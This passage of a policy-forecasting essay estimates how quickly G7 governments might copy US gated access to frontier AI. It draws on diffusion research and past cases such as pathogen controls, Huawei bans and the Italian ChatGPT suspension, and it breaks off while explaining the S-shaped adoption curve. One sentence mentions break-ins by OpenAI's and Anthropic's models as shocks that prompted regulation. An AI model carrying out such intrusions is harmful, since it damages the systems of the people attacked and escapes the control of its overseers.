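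The 94% figure is the most useful for a forecast because it shows coercion stopping a policy. The tobacco industry lobbied state legislatures for laws that barred stricter local ones. But the threat of a ban can temporarily speed a policy's spread. Shipan and Volden cite a study of North Carolina, where the state gave localities three months to pass rules before its prohibition took effect. Localities passed 89 in those months, compared with 16 in all the time before. If Congress moved to forbid state rules on AI and left a similar window, the number of state gates might jump just before it closed.

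### Brussels, Washington and companies that sell one version

Companies can spread rules across countries, as governments can. While the European Union was still negotiating its AI Act, *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) predicted that parts of the Act would spread in two ways. In a *de facto* Brussels Effect, companies sell the version of a product that complies with EU law in other countries too, because separate versions cost more. In a *de jure* effect, other governments write similar laws.

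Building on Anu Bradford's work, they gave conditions for the *de facto* effect. The market must be large enough that companies will not abandon it, and its rules must be stricter than those elsewhere. The regulator must be able to write and enforce those rules well. Customers must keep buying even if compliance makes the product more expensive or worse, and maintaining a second version must be expensive. They expected the effect for some products that the Act calls high-risk, such as medical devices, but thought it less likely for products with regional markets, such as credit scoring.

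Other governments might copy the law because they think it is good, because the EU promotes it in international bodies or attaches trade conditions to it, or because their companies already comply and a matching law would cost them little. These reasons include learning, emulation and coercion, so the "Brussels Effect" is an outcome that several mechanisms can cause.

Siegmann and Anderljung also considered a "Washington Effect" unlikely because they thought the United States would probably not pass stricter legislation than the EU. Four years later, the United States has not passed such legislation, but it has imposed the gates on access through an export directive and a request. The EU did extend the Act to developers of the most capable general-purpose models, as Siegmann and Anderljung had said it might, but those duties do not gate access.

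The effects reached well beyond the US because Anthropic could not keep Fable 5 running for Americans alone, an extreme case of the high cost of a second version. The model came back worldwide with a classifier that American officials had tested. Customers in Paris and Tokyo therefore got a model that the US government had shaped, which was a small-scale *de facto* Washington Effect.

There is much less evidence that laws have followed in either direction. By Siegmann and Anderljung's reasoning, Britain's heavy trade with the EU makes copying more likely, but its ministers still decline to legislate on frontier AI. Britain is only one case, though, and Siegmann and Anderljung were most confident in their prediction for high-risk products.

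A *de facto* effect does not resolve the G7 question as Yes, since the question counts only what the other governments do. It might make a Yes less likely. If a model reaches London with safeguards that Washington demanded, a British minister gains little by demanding them again. Siegmann and Anderljung's reasoning suggests the opposite, because companies that already comply have less reason to object to a matching law. The first effect is probably stronger for release gates, since the government that goes second would face political opposition to gain protection it already has. User gates are different, because only a national authority is well placed to decide which of its own hospitals or power companies should have access.

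### Similar rules without any influence

Maggetti and Gilardi say that governments reacting alike to a common shock are like people opening their umbrellas when it starts to rain. AI has already produced possible shocks of this kind, including the break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models.

A cluster of adoptions can look like regulators influencing one another when they are only responding to the same event. Suppose, using invented numbers, that six regulators decide independently, and that each has a 5% chance of adopting a gate in an ordinary year and a 30% chance in a year with a serious hacking incident. The chance that at least two of them adopt is about 3% in an ordinary year and about 58% in a year with an incident.

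One adoption can be a good reason to expect another even when regulators don't influence each other. If serious incidents happen in one year in five, and each regulator has a 30% chance of adopting in a year with an incident and a 5% chance in other years, its overall chance is 10%. When a forecaster who hasn't heard about any incident learns that one regulator has adopted, the probability that there was an incident rises from 20% to 60%, and the estimate for each other regulator doubles to 20%. The forecaster is right to raise the estimate but would be wrong to conclude that persuading one regulator to adopt would bring in the rest. A forecaster who already knew whether there had been an incident would learn nothing from the adoption about the other regulators' chances.

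Researchers have had trouble telling these mechanisms apart for decades. Maggetti and Gilardi reviewed 114 articles published between 1990 and 2012 and compared the mechanisms that scholars claimed to study with what they measured. Scholars used geographic closeness as a measure of learning ten times, of emulation eleven times and of competition three times. They used similar positions in a network, such as a trading network, as a measure of learning six times, of emulation twelve times and of competition thirteen times. The same data could support three different conclusions. The problem had eased only a little in the later articles, and not at all for emulation.

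Maggetti and Gilardi argue that a valid measure of learning must include whether the policy succeeded. A measure of emulation must show how adoption by others makes a policy seem more appropriate, and a measure of competition must identify actual competitors. Shipan and Volden's measure of learning fails the first standard because it counts the people under a law and leaves out whether the law worked. They defended it by arguing that cities rarely repealed smoking bans and that health research had found the bans effective. That defense is reasonable for smoking bans but not for gated access, where ten adoptions might only be ten responses to one incident.

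Researchers can conclude little from similarity between policies, as a study of AI policy shows. Das and Guha (2026), in *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers*, examined the public lists in which governments record the AI systems they use. They checked which of 23 kinds of information each register asks for and scored the overlap between each pair of registers from 0 to 1. If governments were borrowing from recent examples, registers created close together in time should look more alike. Pairs created within two years of each other averaged 0.540, and pairs further apart averaged 0.504. A difference that large would arise by chance about 18% of the time.

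Das and Guha found no clear geographic grouping either. The registers of Chile and Colombia were the most similar, followed by Mexico's register and a European repository. The first pair looks like influence between neighbours, and the second could be read as a Brussels Effect. Das and Guha treat such patterns as exploratory, because governments with similar administrative problems and few words for describing an AI system will produce similar forms anyway. With so few registers, their test could also have missed a modest effect, so the result does not rule out borrowing.

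To identify a mechanism, they argue, researchers need evidence of relationships among the adopters: a template that one government took from another, technical assistance, shared professional networks, or records of why officials chose a design. For gated access, forecasters can look for this evidence in consultation papers, ministerial testimony and the wording of the rules. Official explanations deserve some suspicion, since a government that gave in to pressure has a reason to say that the evidence persuaded it.

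More than one mechanism can contribute to a single adoption, so each test below makes some explanations more or less likely but rarely settles the matter alone. The row on common shocks comes first because a forecaster should rule out that explanation before choosing among the other four.

| Explanation | Who should adopt, and when | How closely they should copy | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
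|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common shock, no influence | Bodies exposed to the same incident, soon after it, whether or not they have ties | Loosely, with designs that suit each body's own powers | Adoption dates follow the incident; bodies with no contact also act | Borrowed wording; equally exposed bodies without ties to an adopter do nothing |
| Learning | Well-staffed bodies, after results appear | Selectively, keeping what worked | Officials cite evaluations of an earlier gate; adoptions fall off after a visible failure | The body adopted before there were any results |
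| Competition | Direct rivals for the same investment or buyers, while the advantage lasts | Closely on terms that affect costs or reassure buyers | Companies lobby by pointing to a rival country's rule; bodies with the same competitors move together | The adopter and the earlier mover share no market |
| Coercion | Bodies that depend most on a stronger actor, soon after a demand or offer | Almost exactly on the points demanded | A document makes access, money or trade depend on the gate; independent bodies stay out | Bodies that need nothing from the stronger actor adopt at the same rate |
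| Emulation | Smaller bodies and members of the same groups, quickly or not at all | Closely in name and wording, weakly in enforcement | Officials cite peers but no results; the rule has no staff or budget | The body redesigns the gate to fit its own evidence |

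## How often and how fast comparable restrictions have spread

The mechanisms of diffusion help a forecaster judge which governments might copy gated access and why, but a forecaster needs past cases to estimate how many governments usually follow and how long they take. A *reference class* is a set of past cases similar enough to the present one to learn from, and a *base rate* is the share of those cases in which the event happened within a given time. If five of twenty comparable restrictions had reached a quarter of the eligible governments within two years, the base rate for that event would be 25%, and a forecaster would need a reason to start from any other number.

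Gated access to AI is too new to have a base rate of its own. In *When Is the Right Time to Do a Policy Diffusion Study?*, Mallinson and Jansa (2025) studied 83 policies that at least 42 American states had adopted, refitting the same statistical model as more states joined. With fewer than about 20 adopters, the estimated influence of neighbouring states changed substantially between fits. Only one G7 government has clearly gated frontier models, so the evidence has to come from other restrictions.

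### Choosing a reference class

Too few restrictions closely resemble gated access to give a reliable rate of spread, so a broader class is useful as a first check, even though most of its cases are unlike gated access. DellaVigna and Kim (2025), in *Policy Diffusion and Polarization across U.S. States*, followed 602 state laws from the 1950s to 2020. The median law in their main dataset reached 22 of the 48 contiguous states. In any one year, a state without a given law had about a 3% chance of adopting it in the decades up to the 1980s, and about a 5% chance since then. Of the 361 laws they could follow for at least ten years, more than half (190) were still in ten states or fewer in the tenth year, and only 42 had spread to more than thirty.

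Those laws cover subjects from wills to bicycle helmets, and a single circumstance can greatly change how fast a law spreads. When the federal government began paying at least half the cost of Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes, 26 states joined within a year and 37 within two.

For gated access, it probably matters most whether a government can act under powers it already has or must first pass a law. It also matters whether the government has power over the product's maker. The four classes below differ on these points: dangerous goods reserved for vetted users, suppliers excluded on security grounds, general technology law, and AI policy.

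To make the cases comparable, each is timed from when the first adopter announced or enacted its measure to when others took the same step. The first adopter does not count among those eligible to follow. Where possible, the eligible set is the G7, because the main question concerns G7 governments. If the first adopter belongs to the G7, a quarter of the other six governments rounds up to two, and half is three. If it does not, a quarter of the seven rounds up to two, and half rounds up to four.

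### Dangerous goods for vetted users

In 1995 an American microbiologist with far-right ties ordered plague bacteria by post from a commercial collection. The next year the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, created a list of dangerous pathogens and toxins, known as select agents, with rules for transferring them. Congress strengthened the scheme in 2002, after the anthrax letters, and the FBI now checks the people who handle the listed agents. *Trimming tiers*, a review of the programme, reports that the list grew from 46 agents at the start to 79 in 2008. After a presidential order in 2010, officials cut it to 66 and put the most dangerous in a top tier, but kept the restrictions in place.

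France issued an order controlling the possession and transfer of dangerous pathogens in September 2001, and Britain gave its police and ministers powers over laboratories that December. Japan legislated in 2006 and Canada in 2009. A quarter of the other G7 countries had followed after five years and half after ten. Britain's law was part of its response to the attacks of 11 September, which may have influenced it more than the American example did. According to *Pathogen Security*, the World Health Organization's laboratory manual first discussed biosecurity in 2004, so Japan and Canada could draw on an international text that Britain and France had lacked.

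Countries that have adopted similar restrictions are hard to count. *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment*, which compares Australia, Brazil, Canada, the EU, Singapore and the United States, finds that the requirements often sit inside laws on worker protection, genetically modified organisms or waste. Germany licenses work with pathogens under its infection law, which is mainly about public health. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids*, a 2026 legal review, names eight countries besides the United States with strong rules, among them Singapore, whose Biological Agents and Toxins Act dates from 2005. These eight can't be used to estimate how often countries follow, because an international index had singled them out for the strength of their rules.

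The same review covers a closely related restriction that has fared very differently, the screening of synthetic DNA orders. Laboratories can order DNA made to a sequence they specify, and some of those sequences come from dangerous viruses. Screening means that the supplier checks both the sequence and the buyer before shipping. The US government published voluntary guidance on screening in October 2010, and Britain published its own in October 2024. France has added synthetic material to its lists of controlled pathogens but has not told suppliers how to screen orders. Singapore controls exports of such material, but its domestic law still lists only natural pathogens.

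In 2024 the United States tried to require federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen orders, which it had previously only advised. In May 2025 a presidential order told officials to revise or replace that framework. Adoption was probably slower because no attack with mail-order DNA had forced governments to act and because the larger suppliers already screened orders through an industry consortium. That voluntary screening has a close parallel in AI, where OpenAI and Anthropic restricted user access before any government asked them to.

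Explosives precursors are ordinary chemicals, such as fertilisers and strong hydrogen peroxide, that can be made into bombs. Australian governments agreed in 2004 to license users of ammonium nitrate. Canada began requiring sellers to register and check buyers in 2008. The EU's Regulation 98/2013, which applied from September 2014, barred the public from buying the riskier concentrations unless a member state chose to license them. Britain was then a member, so this one decision covered four G7 countries. A forecaster who treats an EU measure as one adoption, as the G7 question does, would count only two more decisions in the nine years after Australia's.

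The American attempt failed. In 2007 Congress ordered the Department of Homeland Security to register buyers and sellers of ammonium nitrate, but the department never completed the rule it proposed in 2011. In 2023 Congress also let the legal authority expire for a separate programme that checked workers at high-risk chemical plants against terrorism records.

Restrictions on medicines have spread differently. Thalidomide causes severe birth defects, and when the US Food and Drug Administration approved it in 1998 for a complication of leprosy, it required doctors, pharmacies and patients to register. The EU approved the drug in 2008 with a pregnancy prevention programme attached. Japan did so the same year, and Canada in 2010, so all six other G7 countries adopted a form of gated access. The ten-year delay mostly reflects when companies applied to sell the drug, so it is little evidence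 of regulators' reluctance. Each regulator already had the power to set conditions, and each kept gated access for a drug that arrived with a known danger and a working system for restricting it.

Regulators can also remove such gates. In 2025 the FDA dropped the registry for clozapine, an antipsychotic that can dangerously lower a patient's white blood cell count, because it no longer considered the registry necessary.

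### Suppliers excluded on security grounds

In August 2018 Australia barred from its 5G mobile networks any supplier likely to take orders from a foreign government, which shut out the Chinese company Huawei. Procurement guidelines Japan issued that December had the same effect on government purchases. In November 2019 the US Federal Communications Commission stopped carriers from spending federal subsidies on Huawei equipment. In July 2020 Britain ordered operators to remove Huawei equipment from 5G networks by the end of 2027, and France's cybersecurity agency began limiting how long operators could keep using it. Canada announced a ban in May 2022, and Germany agreed with its operators in July 2024 to phase the equipment out. Italy intervened in individual contracts.

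Four of the seven G7 governments acted within 23 months of Australia, and six within six years. The first American and Japanese measures covered public money, while Britain's covered private networks. Canada's announcement lacked a legal basis because the bill that would have supplied one died in January 2025. If only binding rules and signed agreements count, the six-year total falls to five.

Washington lobbied its allies throughout, and it also changed the circumstances in which they made their decisions. Britain had settled on a 35% cap for Huawei in January 2020. In May the United States cut Huawei off from chips made with American technology. British security officials concluded that they could no longer vouch for the equipment, and the government replaced the cap with a ban. This resembles indirect coercion, in which a large country changes the situation smaller ones face. The United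 States could apply the same kind of pressure with frontier models.

EU member states agreed a common set of 5G security measures in January 2020. In June 2023 the European Commission reported that 24 of the 27 had adopted or were preparing powers to restrict suppliers, but only ten had used them.

Bans on TikTok on government devices spread faster than any other restriction in these four classes. Congress barred the app from federal devices at the end of December 2022. Canada followed in late February 2023, Britain on 16 March and France, which included other recreational apps, on 24 March. Half of the other G7 governments had acted in about twelve weeks. A government can ban an app from its staff's work phones as their employer, without a statute or compensation, and it loses little by doing without TikTok. Enforcement can also be loose. The White House opened a TikTok account in August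 2025 while the federal device ban was still law.

Restrictions on the Chinese AI model DeepSeek are a closer comparison than those on TikTok, and they spread less evenly. At the end of January 2025, days after DeepSeek became popular, Taiwan told its agencies not to use it. Australia banned it from government systems on 4 February, and Canada's government restricted it on official devices the same week. Several American states and individual federal agencies also restricted it, but by the middle of 2025 Britain, Germany and Japan had no government-wide ban. DeepSeek's weights are public, so an agency can run the model on its own machines without sending data to China. That made a blanket ban harder to justify than it had been for TikTok.

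### General technology law

A breach notification law requires an organisation to tell people when it has lost control of their personal data. California passed the world's first in 2002, according to Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *Data Breach Notification in the United States 2022 Report* (2022), and the law took effect in 2003. No other state copied it for two years. Then, in February 2005, the data broker ChoicePoint admitted that it had sold the records of about 145,000 people to fraudsters. It first notified only Californians, because no other state required it to, and legislators elsewhere had to explain why their residents had no such right.

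More than twenty states passed data breach notification laws in 2005. Over half the states had one by the end of 2006, and all but seven did by the end of 2008. The last two, South Dakota and Alabama, passed theirs in 2018. Saniuk-Heinig, Forbes and Scanlon, who chart the laws for the privacy professionals' association IAPP, count 54 today, including those of the District of Columbia and three territories.

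A quarter of the states had followed after three years and half after four, exceptionally fast compared with the laws DellaVigna and Kim studied. As of December 2004, however, the law had not spread at all. The scandal mattered so much because the existing law had made it visible. A hacking incident abroad that left American users of a gated model unharmed could similarly help AI gates spread, although that contrast would be much harder to notice than a letter arriving in one state and not in another.

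National data protection laws took decades to spread. Sweden passed the first in 1973. *2020 ends a decade of 62 new data privacy laws* (Greenleaf and Cottier) counts 10, 10, 20, 40 and 62 new countries in each decade from the 1970s to the 2010s, for a total of 142 by the end of 2019. *172 countries with data privacy laws* (Greenleaf, 2025) puts the total at 172 by March 2025, an average of 3.3 new countries a year since 1973 and 5.4 a year since 2020. IAPP's *Notes on the updated global privacy law and DPA directory* uses a wider list that includes territories and finds data protection frameworks in 179 of 240 jurisdictions. *Global data privacy laws 2025* (Greenleaf, 2025) concludes that so few countries now lack a law that changes to existing laws matter more than new adoptions.

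The base rate depends heavily on which countries are counted. *Global Tables of Data Privacy Laws and Bills* (Greenleaf 2015) lists the year of each jurisdiction's first data privacy law. The 49th jurisdiction legislated in 2001 and the 97th in 2011, so these laws reached a quarter of the world's countries about 28 years after 1973 and half after about 38. (The list includes some territories, so the true times are slightly longer.) In the G7, the first laws came in 1974 in the United States, 1977 in Germany, 1978 in France, 1983 in Canada, 1984 in Britain, 1996 in Italy and 2003 in Japan. A quarter of the group had a law after four years, half after ten and all after thirty. Excluding the American act, which covers only federal agencies, adds a year to both the four-year and ten-year figures.

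Rich countries with similar administrations followed Sweden about four to seven times as fast as the world as a whole. Forecasts about allied governments should use the faster figures, and global forecasts the slower ones.

Greenleaf's tables also list laws that had passed but were not in force. The Seychelles and St Vincent and the Grenadines had each passed a law in 2003 that was still not in force in January 2015. The Falkland Islands never brought a 1995 ordinance into force. Among the 21 jurisdictions with official bills or drafts, Barbados had been working on one since 2005 and Turkey since 2003. The G7 question counts only measures in force, so a bill still before a parliament in late 2027 would come too late to count.

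The EU's 1995 data protection directive gave other countries a commercial reason to pass similar laws, because it restricted transfers of personal data to countries without adequate protection. Countries that adopt gated access to frontier AI don't yet gain a comparable commercial benefit.

### AI policy

Britain launched an AI safety institute, a public body that tests advanced models, at the summit it hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The United States announced one that same week, and Japan opened its own in February 2024. Canada followed in November 2024 and France in January 2025. Two of the other six G7 governments had therefore followed within about three months, and a third within about a year. Officials met repeatedly at summits, and an institute needs only a modest budget and no power over companies. We would expect emulation to produce this kind of quick, shallow spread.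 The British and American bodies later dropped "safety" from their names. None of the institutes restricts access to AI models, so the speed at which they spread sets an upper limit for measures that do.

Italy is the opposite case. At the end of March 2023, its data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, saying the company had no legal basis for training on personal data and did not check users' ages. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy. It restored the service four weeks later, on 28 April, after adding privacy notices, a form for objecting to the use of one's data and an age check.

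None of the 26 other EU countries followed Italy in suspending ChatGPT, although their authorities enforced the same regulation, the General Data Protection Regulation, with the same power to stop processing. Italy's order was widely reported, and the complaint applied equally to their own citizens. Spain's authority responded by opening an investigation, and the EU authorities jointly created a task force in April to coordinate their approach. Italy's authority moved first again in January 2025, when it blocked DeepSeek. South Korea then suspended new downloads of the app for about two months over privacy, but the other EU authorities again did not impose a similar national block.

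The Italian suspension resembles the American directive of June 2026 more closely than any other case here. Both were sudden orders against one company's model under an older law. In both cases, the developer switched the model off for more people than the regulator's concern required, and the order ended within weeks in exchange for new safeguards. Regulators elsewhere may have decided that Italy had already obtained the changes they wanted. OpenAI's new privacy form was available across Europe, so a second suspension would have gained them little. Other governments would likewise gain little from suspending Fable 5.

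### The speeds side by side

The dates in the table are matters of record, but the times are estimates because they depend on judgments about who was eligible and which measures were similar enough to count.

| Case | First adopter | Eligible to follow | Followed | Time to a quarter | Time to half | Repealed or lifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pathogens for vetted laboratories | US, 1996 | 6 other G7 | At least 4 | 5 years | 10 years | None found; US list cut from 79 agents to 66 |
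| Explosives precursors | Australia, 2004 | 7 G7 | 5, four of them through one EU regulation | 9 years | 9 years | None found |
| Thalidomide with registration or a similar programme | US, 1998 | 6 other G7 | 6, four of them through one EU approval | 10 years | 10 years | None found; US ended a similar registry for clozapine |
| Guidance on screening DNA orders | US, 2010 | 6 other G7 | 1 found | Not reached | Not reached | US ordered a rewrite of its 2024 framework |
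| Huawei in 5G | Australia, 2018 | 7 G7 | 6, or 5 if only binding measures count | 15 months | 23 months | None found |
| TikTok on government devices | US, December 2022 | 6 other G7 | At least 3 | 11 weeks | 12 weeks | None found |
| DeepSeek on government devices | Taiwan, January 2025 | 7 G7 | 1 found by mid-2025 | Not reached by mid-2025 | Not reached by mid-2025 | None found |
| Breach notification | California, 2002 | 49 other states | 49 | 3 years | 4 years | None |
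| Data protection, worldwide | Sweden, 1973 | About 195 countries | 171 by March 2025 | About 28 years | About 38 years | Not tracked |
| Data protection, G7 | Sweden, 1973 | 7 G7 | 7 | 4 years | 10 years | None |
| AI safety institutes | UK, November 2023 | 6 other G7 | 4 by early 2025 | 3 months | 12 months | None found; two renamed |
| Suspension of ChatGPT | Italy, March 2023 | 26 other EU countries | 0 | Never | Never | Lifted after four weeks |

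These restrictions are rarely repealed, except for sudden orders such as Italy's and the American directive of June 2026. States so seldom rescind laws that DellaVigna and Kim's main dataset does not record when they do.

### Why well-known cases overstate the rate

Studies of diffusion include breach notification laws because every state adopted them. A law that one state passed and no other copied goes unstudied, so a forecaster who searches for examples of spread will find mostly successes. Researchers call this pro-innovation bias.

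Karch, Nicholson-Crotty and colleagues (2016) measured how widely policies spread using interstate compacts, which are formal agreements that American states may join. Compacts suit this better than ordinary laws because a complete list of them exists, including the failures. Of 43 national compacts, eight had at least 41 members, but twenty had ten or fewer, and five had never taken effect because only one state had joined. By contrast, the 23 policies in a review of earlier diffusion studies averaged 29 adopters.

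The bias also distorts explanations of why policies spread. When Karch and colleagues restricted their analysis to the 19 compacts with at least 20 members, the influence of neighbouring states looked more than twice as large as it did across all 43, and a policy's complexity appeared to matter more than four times as much. The number of earlier adopters, however, mattered almost twice as much across all 43 as among the 19. A forecaster who studied only widely adopted policies would therefore put too much weight on whether a neighbour had acted and too little on how many other states had.

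Even large datasets can overrepresent policies that spread. DellaVigna and Kim excluded from their yearly estimates any policy that ended with fewer than five adopters or spread over less than three years, so their 3% to 5% describes only laws that had already spread. *Policy Diffusion Speed* (2022), a replication with the same main database, is somewhat reassuring about the database's convenience sample. Its basic results held in one attempt to reweight the policies to resemble the full population, although that test could include only policies that somebody had recorded.

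The table has the same weakness, because its cases are ones people remember. A search for failures turns up several more. India banned TikTok outright in June 2020, but when Congress passed its law forcing a sale or a ban almost four years later, no G7 country had banned the app nationally. Other failures include the unfinished American rule on ammonium nitrate and the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which Washington rescinded before most of it applied. The Health Care Compact, which asked Congress to hand health policy to its member states, had attracted only four states when Karch and colleagues published. Mallinson and Jansa judge that it was politically infeasible in many other states.

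How much to discount a rate taken from celebrated cases is a matter of judgment. Only 19 of the 43 compacts (44%) reached 20 states, but someone who knew only those 19 would put the chance of reaching that size at 100%. Halving such a rate is therefore a reasonable first correction, though it is only an estimate.

Ending a count too early causes the opposite error. The best-known early study of state lotteries ended in 1986, 22 years after New Hampshire adopted its lottery. By then 27 states had one, but Mallinson and Jansa note that 44 did by 2013, so the earlier study missed 17 states. This error matters less for a question that closes at the end of 2027, because only adoptions before the deadline count, but it matters a good deal when asking whether gated access will eventually become normal.

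### Which class fits which gate

User gates are designed like the rules on pathogens and precursors, since both let people who have been checked obtain something dangerous. If governments write user gates into law, the spread of those earlier rules suggests that it will take five to ten years for even a quarter of the G7 to follow. The DNA screening case suggests that it may take even longer if suppliers already do the checking.

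But a government can also create a user gate by instruction or agreement, without a new law, as with the restrictions on TikTok and some of those on Huawei. The three cases in the table that reached a quarter of the G7 within eighteen months were Huawei, TikTok and the safety institutes. In each, governments could start under powers or budgets they already had. Among the cases that depended on new legislation in most countries, breach notification was the quickest, at three years.

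The fast cases still overstate how quickly user gates are likely to spread. Banning an app requires a memorandum, whereas vetting users requires criteria, staff to apply them and a way to deal with people wrongly refused. Officials lost little by banning TikTok from government devices, but they may lose a great deal if a gate keeps a hospital from a model that finds flaws in its software. User gates that rest on instructions and agreements should therefore spread more slowly than the device bans and faster than the pathogen laws. That range, from a few months to ten years, is too wide to be useful unless it is narrowed by venue.

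Controls on dangerous goods offer no close match for a release gate, which tests the product and does not check the buyer. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, look instead to American systems that require approval before sale or operation. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies an aircraft's design and then its production. The Food and Drug Administration reviews a medicine in stages. A nuclear plant has needed both a permit to build and a licence to operate. They observe that governments usually act after a disaster. For example, a mid-air collision over the Grand Canyon in 1956 led to the creation of the FAA.

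In 1938, after a toxic syrup had killed about a hundred people, Congress required proof that medicines were safe before they could be sold. The European Economic Community made approval a condition of sale in 1965, after thalidomide. Britain moved sooner through a voluntary scheme. From 1964, its drug companies agreed not to market a new medicine until an expert committee had cleared it, and Parliament replaced the scheme with the Medicines Act of 1968. Approval before release has spread fastest through voluntary arrangements like this one, and the American AI framework of 2026 is also voluntary. The British scheme worked because the companies sold there and wanted the committee's approval. Frontier AI developers have less reason to make a similar commitment to a small market.

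Italy's order is the only direct precedent for a sudden order against a single model that has a clear set of possible followers, and none of those 26 authorities followed it. One case cannot establish that the true rate is near zero, but the 26 authorities had the legal power, the same grounds and a month to act, which is more than most governments would have if Washington suspended another model. The starting rate for release gates should therefore be well below the rate for user gates, and it should rise mainly where a government already controls what may be sold, as medical regulators do.

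## From past adoptions to a probability

The G7 question asks for the chance that something happens in the next thirteen months, but the previous section gives only speeds, such as a quarter of the G7 in fifteen months. Political scientists work out such chances with event history analysis, which estimates how likely a government that has not yet adopted a policy is to adopt it in a given year. *State Lottery Adoptions as Policy Innovations* (Berry and Berry, 1990) brought the method into research on policy diffusion. Earlier studies had explained adoption either by a state's own characteristics or by what its neighbours did, and this paper put both into one equation.

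### One row per state per year

The data run from 1964, when New Hampshire became the first state to run a lottery, to 1986. Each of the 48 contiguous states has one row for every year in which it could still adopt. New York adopted in 1967, so it has a 0 for each earlier year, a 1 for 1967, and no rows after that. A state with no lottery by 1986 has only zeros. About 3% of the 901 rows, or state-years, are adoptions.

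That 3% is the average *hazard rate*, the chance that a body which has not yet adopted does so in the next period:

> hazard (h) = adoptions ÷ unit-years at risk

If the hazard stays constant, the chance that one body adopts within T years is:

> P(adopts within T years) = 1 − (1 − h)^T

A state with an annual hazard of 3% has a 26% chance of adopting within ten years. Adding 3% for each year would give 30%, which is too high because a state can adopt only once.

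The hazard is rarely the same for every state or every year, so researchers let it vary with a regression. A common form is logistic:

> log(h ÷ (1 − h)) = a + b × (the state's own traits) + c × (adoption by others)

The left side is the logarithm of the odds, which keeps h between 0 and 1 whatever values the predictors take. The number *a* sets the baseline, and *b* and *c* measure how much each predictor moves the odds. Berry and Berry used a similar form called probit.

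In their results, a state with average income, middling finances and an election for governor that year had a 1.3% chance of adopting a lottery if none of its neighbours had one. The chance was 4.2% with two neighbours that had lotteries and 11% with four. In the year after an election, it was only 2.2% even with four. Neighbours mattered much more when politicians already had a reason to act, so a forecaster who counts earlier adopters but ignores conditions inside the next government will misjudge how much those adopters matter.

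### Which predictors hold up across many policies

Lotteries are only one policy, and neighbours had an unusual influence on them because people can drive across a border to buy a ticket. To look for general patterns, Boehmke, Brockway and colleagues (2020) assembled the State Policy Innovation and Diffusion database (*SPID*), which records the year each state adopted each of more than 700 policies. About a quarter of the policies came from the Uniform Law Commission, which drafts non-partisan laws for states to enact, so the database leans towards laws designed to be copied.

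DellaVigna and Kim drew most of their 602 laws from this database. For each state that had yet to adopt a law, they measured whether earlier adopters were concentrated among the states most like it, on a scale from −1 to +1. For example, if 16 states have a law and five of them are among the 15 states most like a given state, the measure is close to 0, because chance would produce about that many. If ten are, it is almost 1. The table gives the estimated coefficients for two decades, then uses the later ones to show how a state's 5% yearly chance of adoption changes when the measure goes from 0 to 1.

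| Earlier adopters concentrated among states that | Coefficient, 1970s | Coefficient, 2010s | A 5% chance becomes (2010s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| are nearest | 0.36 | 0.42 | 7.4% |
| have a similar population and economy | 0.15 | 0.20 | 6.0% |
| vote similarly for president | 0.10 | 0.48 | 7.8% |
| have the same party in full control | 0.12 | 0.64 | 9.1% |

For decades, states have been modestly more likely to adopt a policy if nearby or economically similar states already had it. Politics barely mattered before 2000 but is now the strongest predictor, though shared party control helps predict adoption only for states where one party holds the governorship and both legislative chambers. When DellaVigna and Kim added measures of voters' opinions and of migration between states, the coefficients on distance and economic similarity fell by nearly half, while the one on party control hardly changed.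 A state's income and population did not reliably predict adoption.

The American party results cannot be carried over to six countries with different party systems, but the effect sizes are more useful. No single predictor doubled a state's yearly chance of adoption, although a state where all four favored adoption would go from 5% to about 23%. A forecaster should therefore focus mostly on the baseline, and usually adjust it by less than a factor of two for resemblance to earlier adopters.

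Mallinson (2021), in *What Do We Know About How Policies Spread?*, pooled 507 statistical models from 185 articles on the American states and reached a similar conclusion. On average, a state was more likely to adopt a policy if its neighbours had, and less likely if it was ideologically distant from earlier adopters. Mallinson also found signs that studies with null results on these two predictors had gone unpublished, so the true average effects are probably smaller. Neighbours stood out as an influence on policies about morality and how government is run. For regulatory policies, which include gated access, the main influences were liberal citizens, who made adoption more likely, and Republican or divided government, which made it less likely.

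Mallinson and Jansa found the neighbour effect weaker still when they fitted the same model separately to each of their 83 widely adopted policies. The effect reached conventional statistical significance at any point in a policy's spread for only 22 of them. For lotteries, it became significant early and remained so as more states adopted them. For laws protecting victims of sex crimes in court, it gained and lost significance as the number of adopters rose from 30 to 48. Similarly, an early study found that medical marijuana laws spread between ideologically similar states, but that effect disappeared when Mallinson and a colleague repeated the analysis with more adoptions.

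### Predicting adoptions the models have not seen

A regression can fit past adoptions well and still forecast badly. Connor and Clauset (2018), in *Predicting the outcomes of policy diffusion from U.S. states to federal law*, ran one of the few direct tests. They took 170 policies that had begun in the states, 81 of which later became national, and described each by 40 traits, including its subject, its era and the wealth, ideology and region of its early adopters. They fitted models to three quarters of the policies and used them to predict whether the rest became national. The predictions were right 57% of the time, compared with 52% for predicting that no policy would become national. A model using only the five most informative traits was right 51.8% of the time.

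They also couldn't predict how many states had to act before Washington did. The number was spread almost evenly from 1 to 49, and always guessing the average, about 25, beat every model they tried. They conclude that forecasters should assume by default that a policy's traits don't help predict whether it goes national. This finding is about federal action and doesn't settle whether models can predict which state will adopt next.

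The evidence on that narrower question is a little better. Desmarais, Harden and Boehmke (2014), in *Persistent Policy Pathways*, used 187 policies to infer which states habitually follow which, basing each year's predictions only on earlier adoptions. Only 10% to 20% of the links they found joined neighbouring states. States with more followers in this network also appeared more often in newspaper reports of laws "modeled after" another state's, which suggests that the links are partly real. But the method needed an average of about 1,900 adoptions to infer the links for each year, and G7 governments have adopted far fewer AI rules than that.

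### The S-shaped curve, and why it fails early

Researchers usually describe the S-shaped curve of adoption with a formula for logistic growth:

> adopters at time t = K ÷ (1 + e^(−r(t − m)))

Here K is the final number of adopters, r is the speed of growth, and m is the date by which half of them have adopted. A forecaster who knew all three could calculate the number of adopters on any date.

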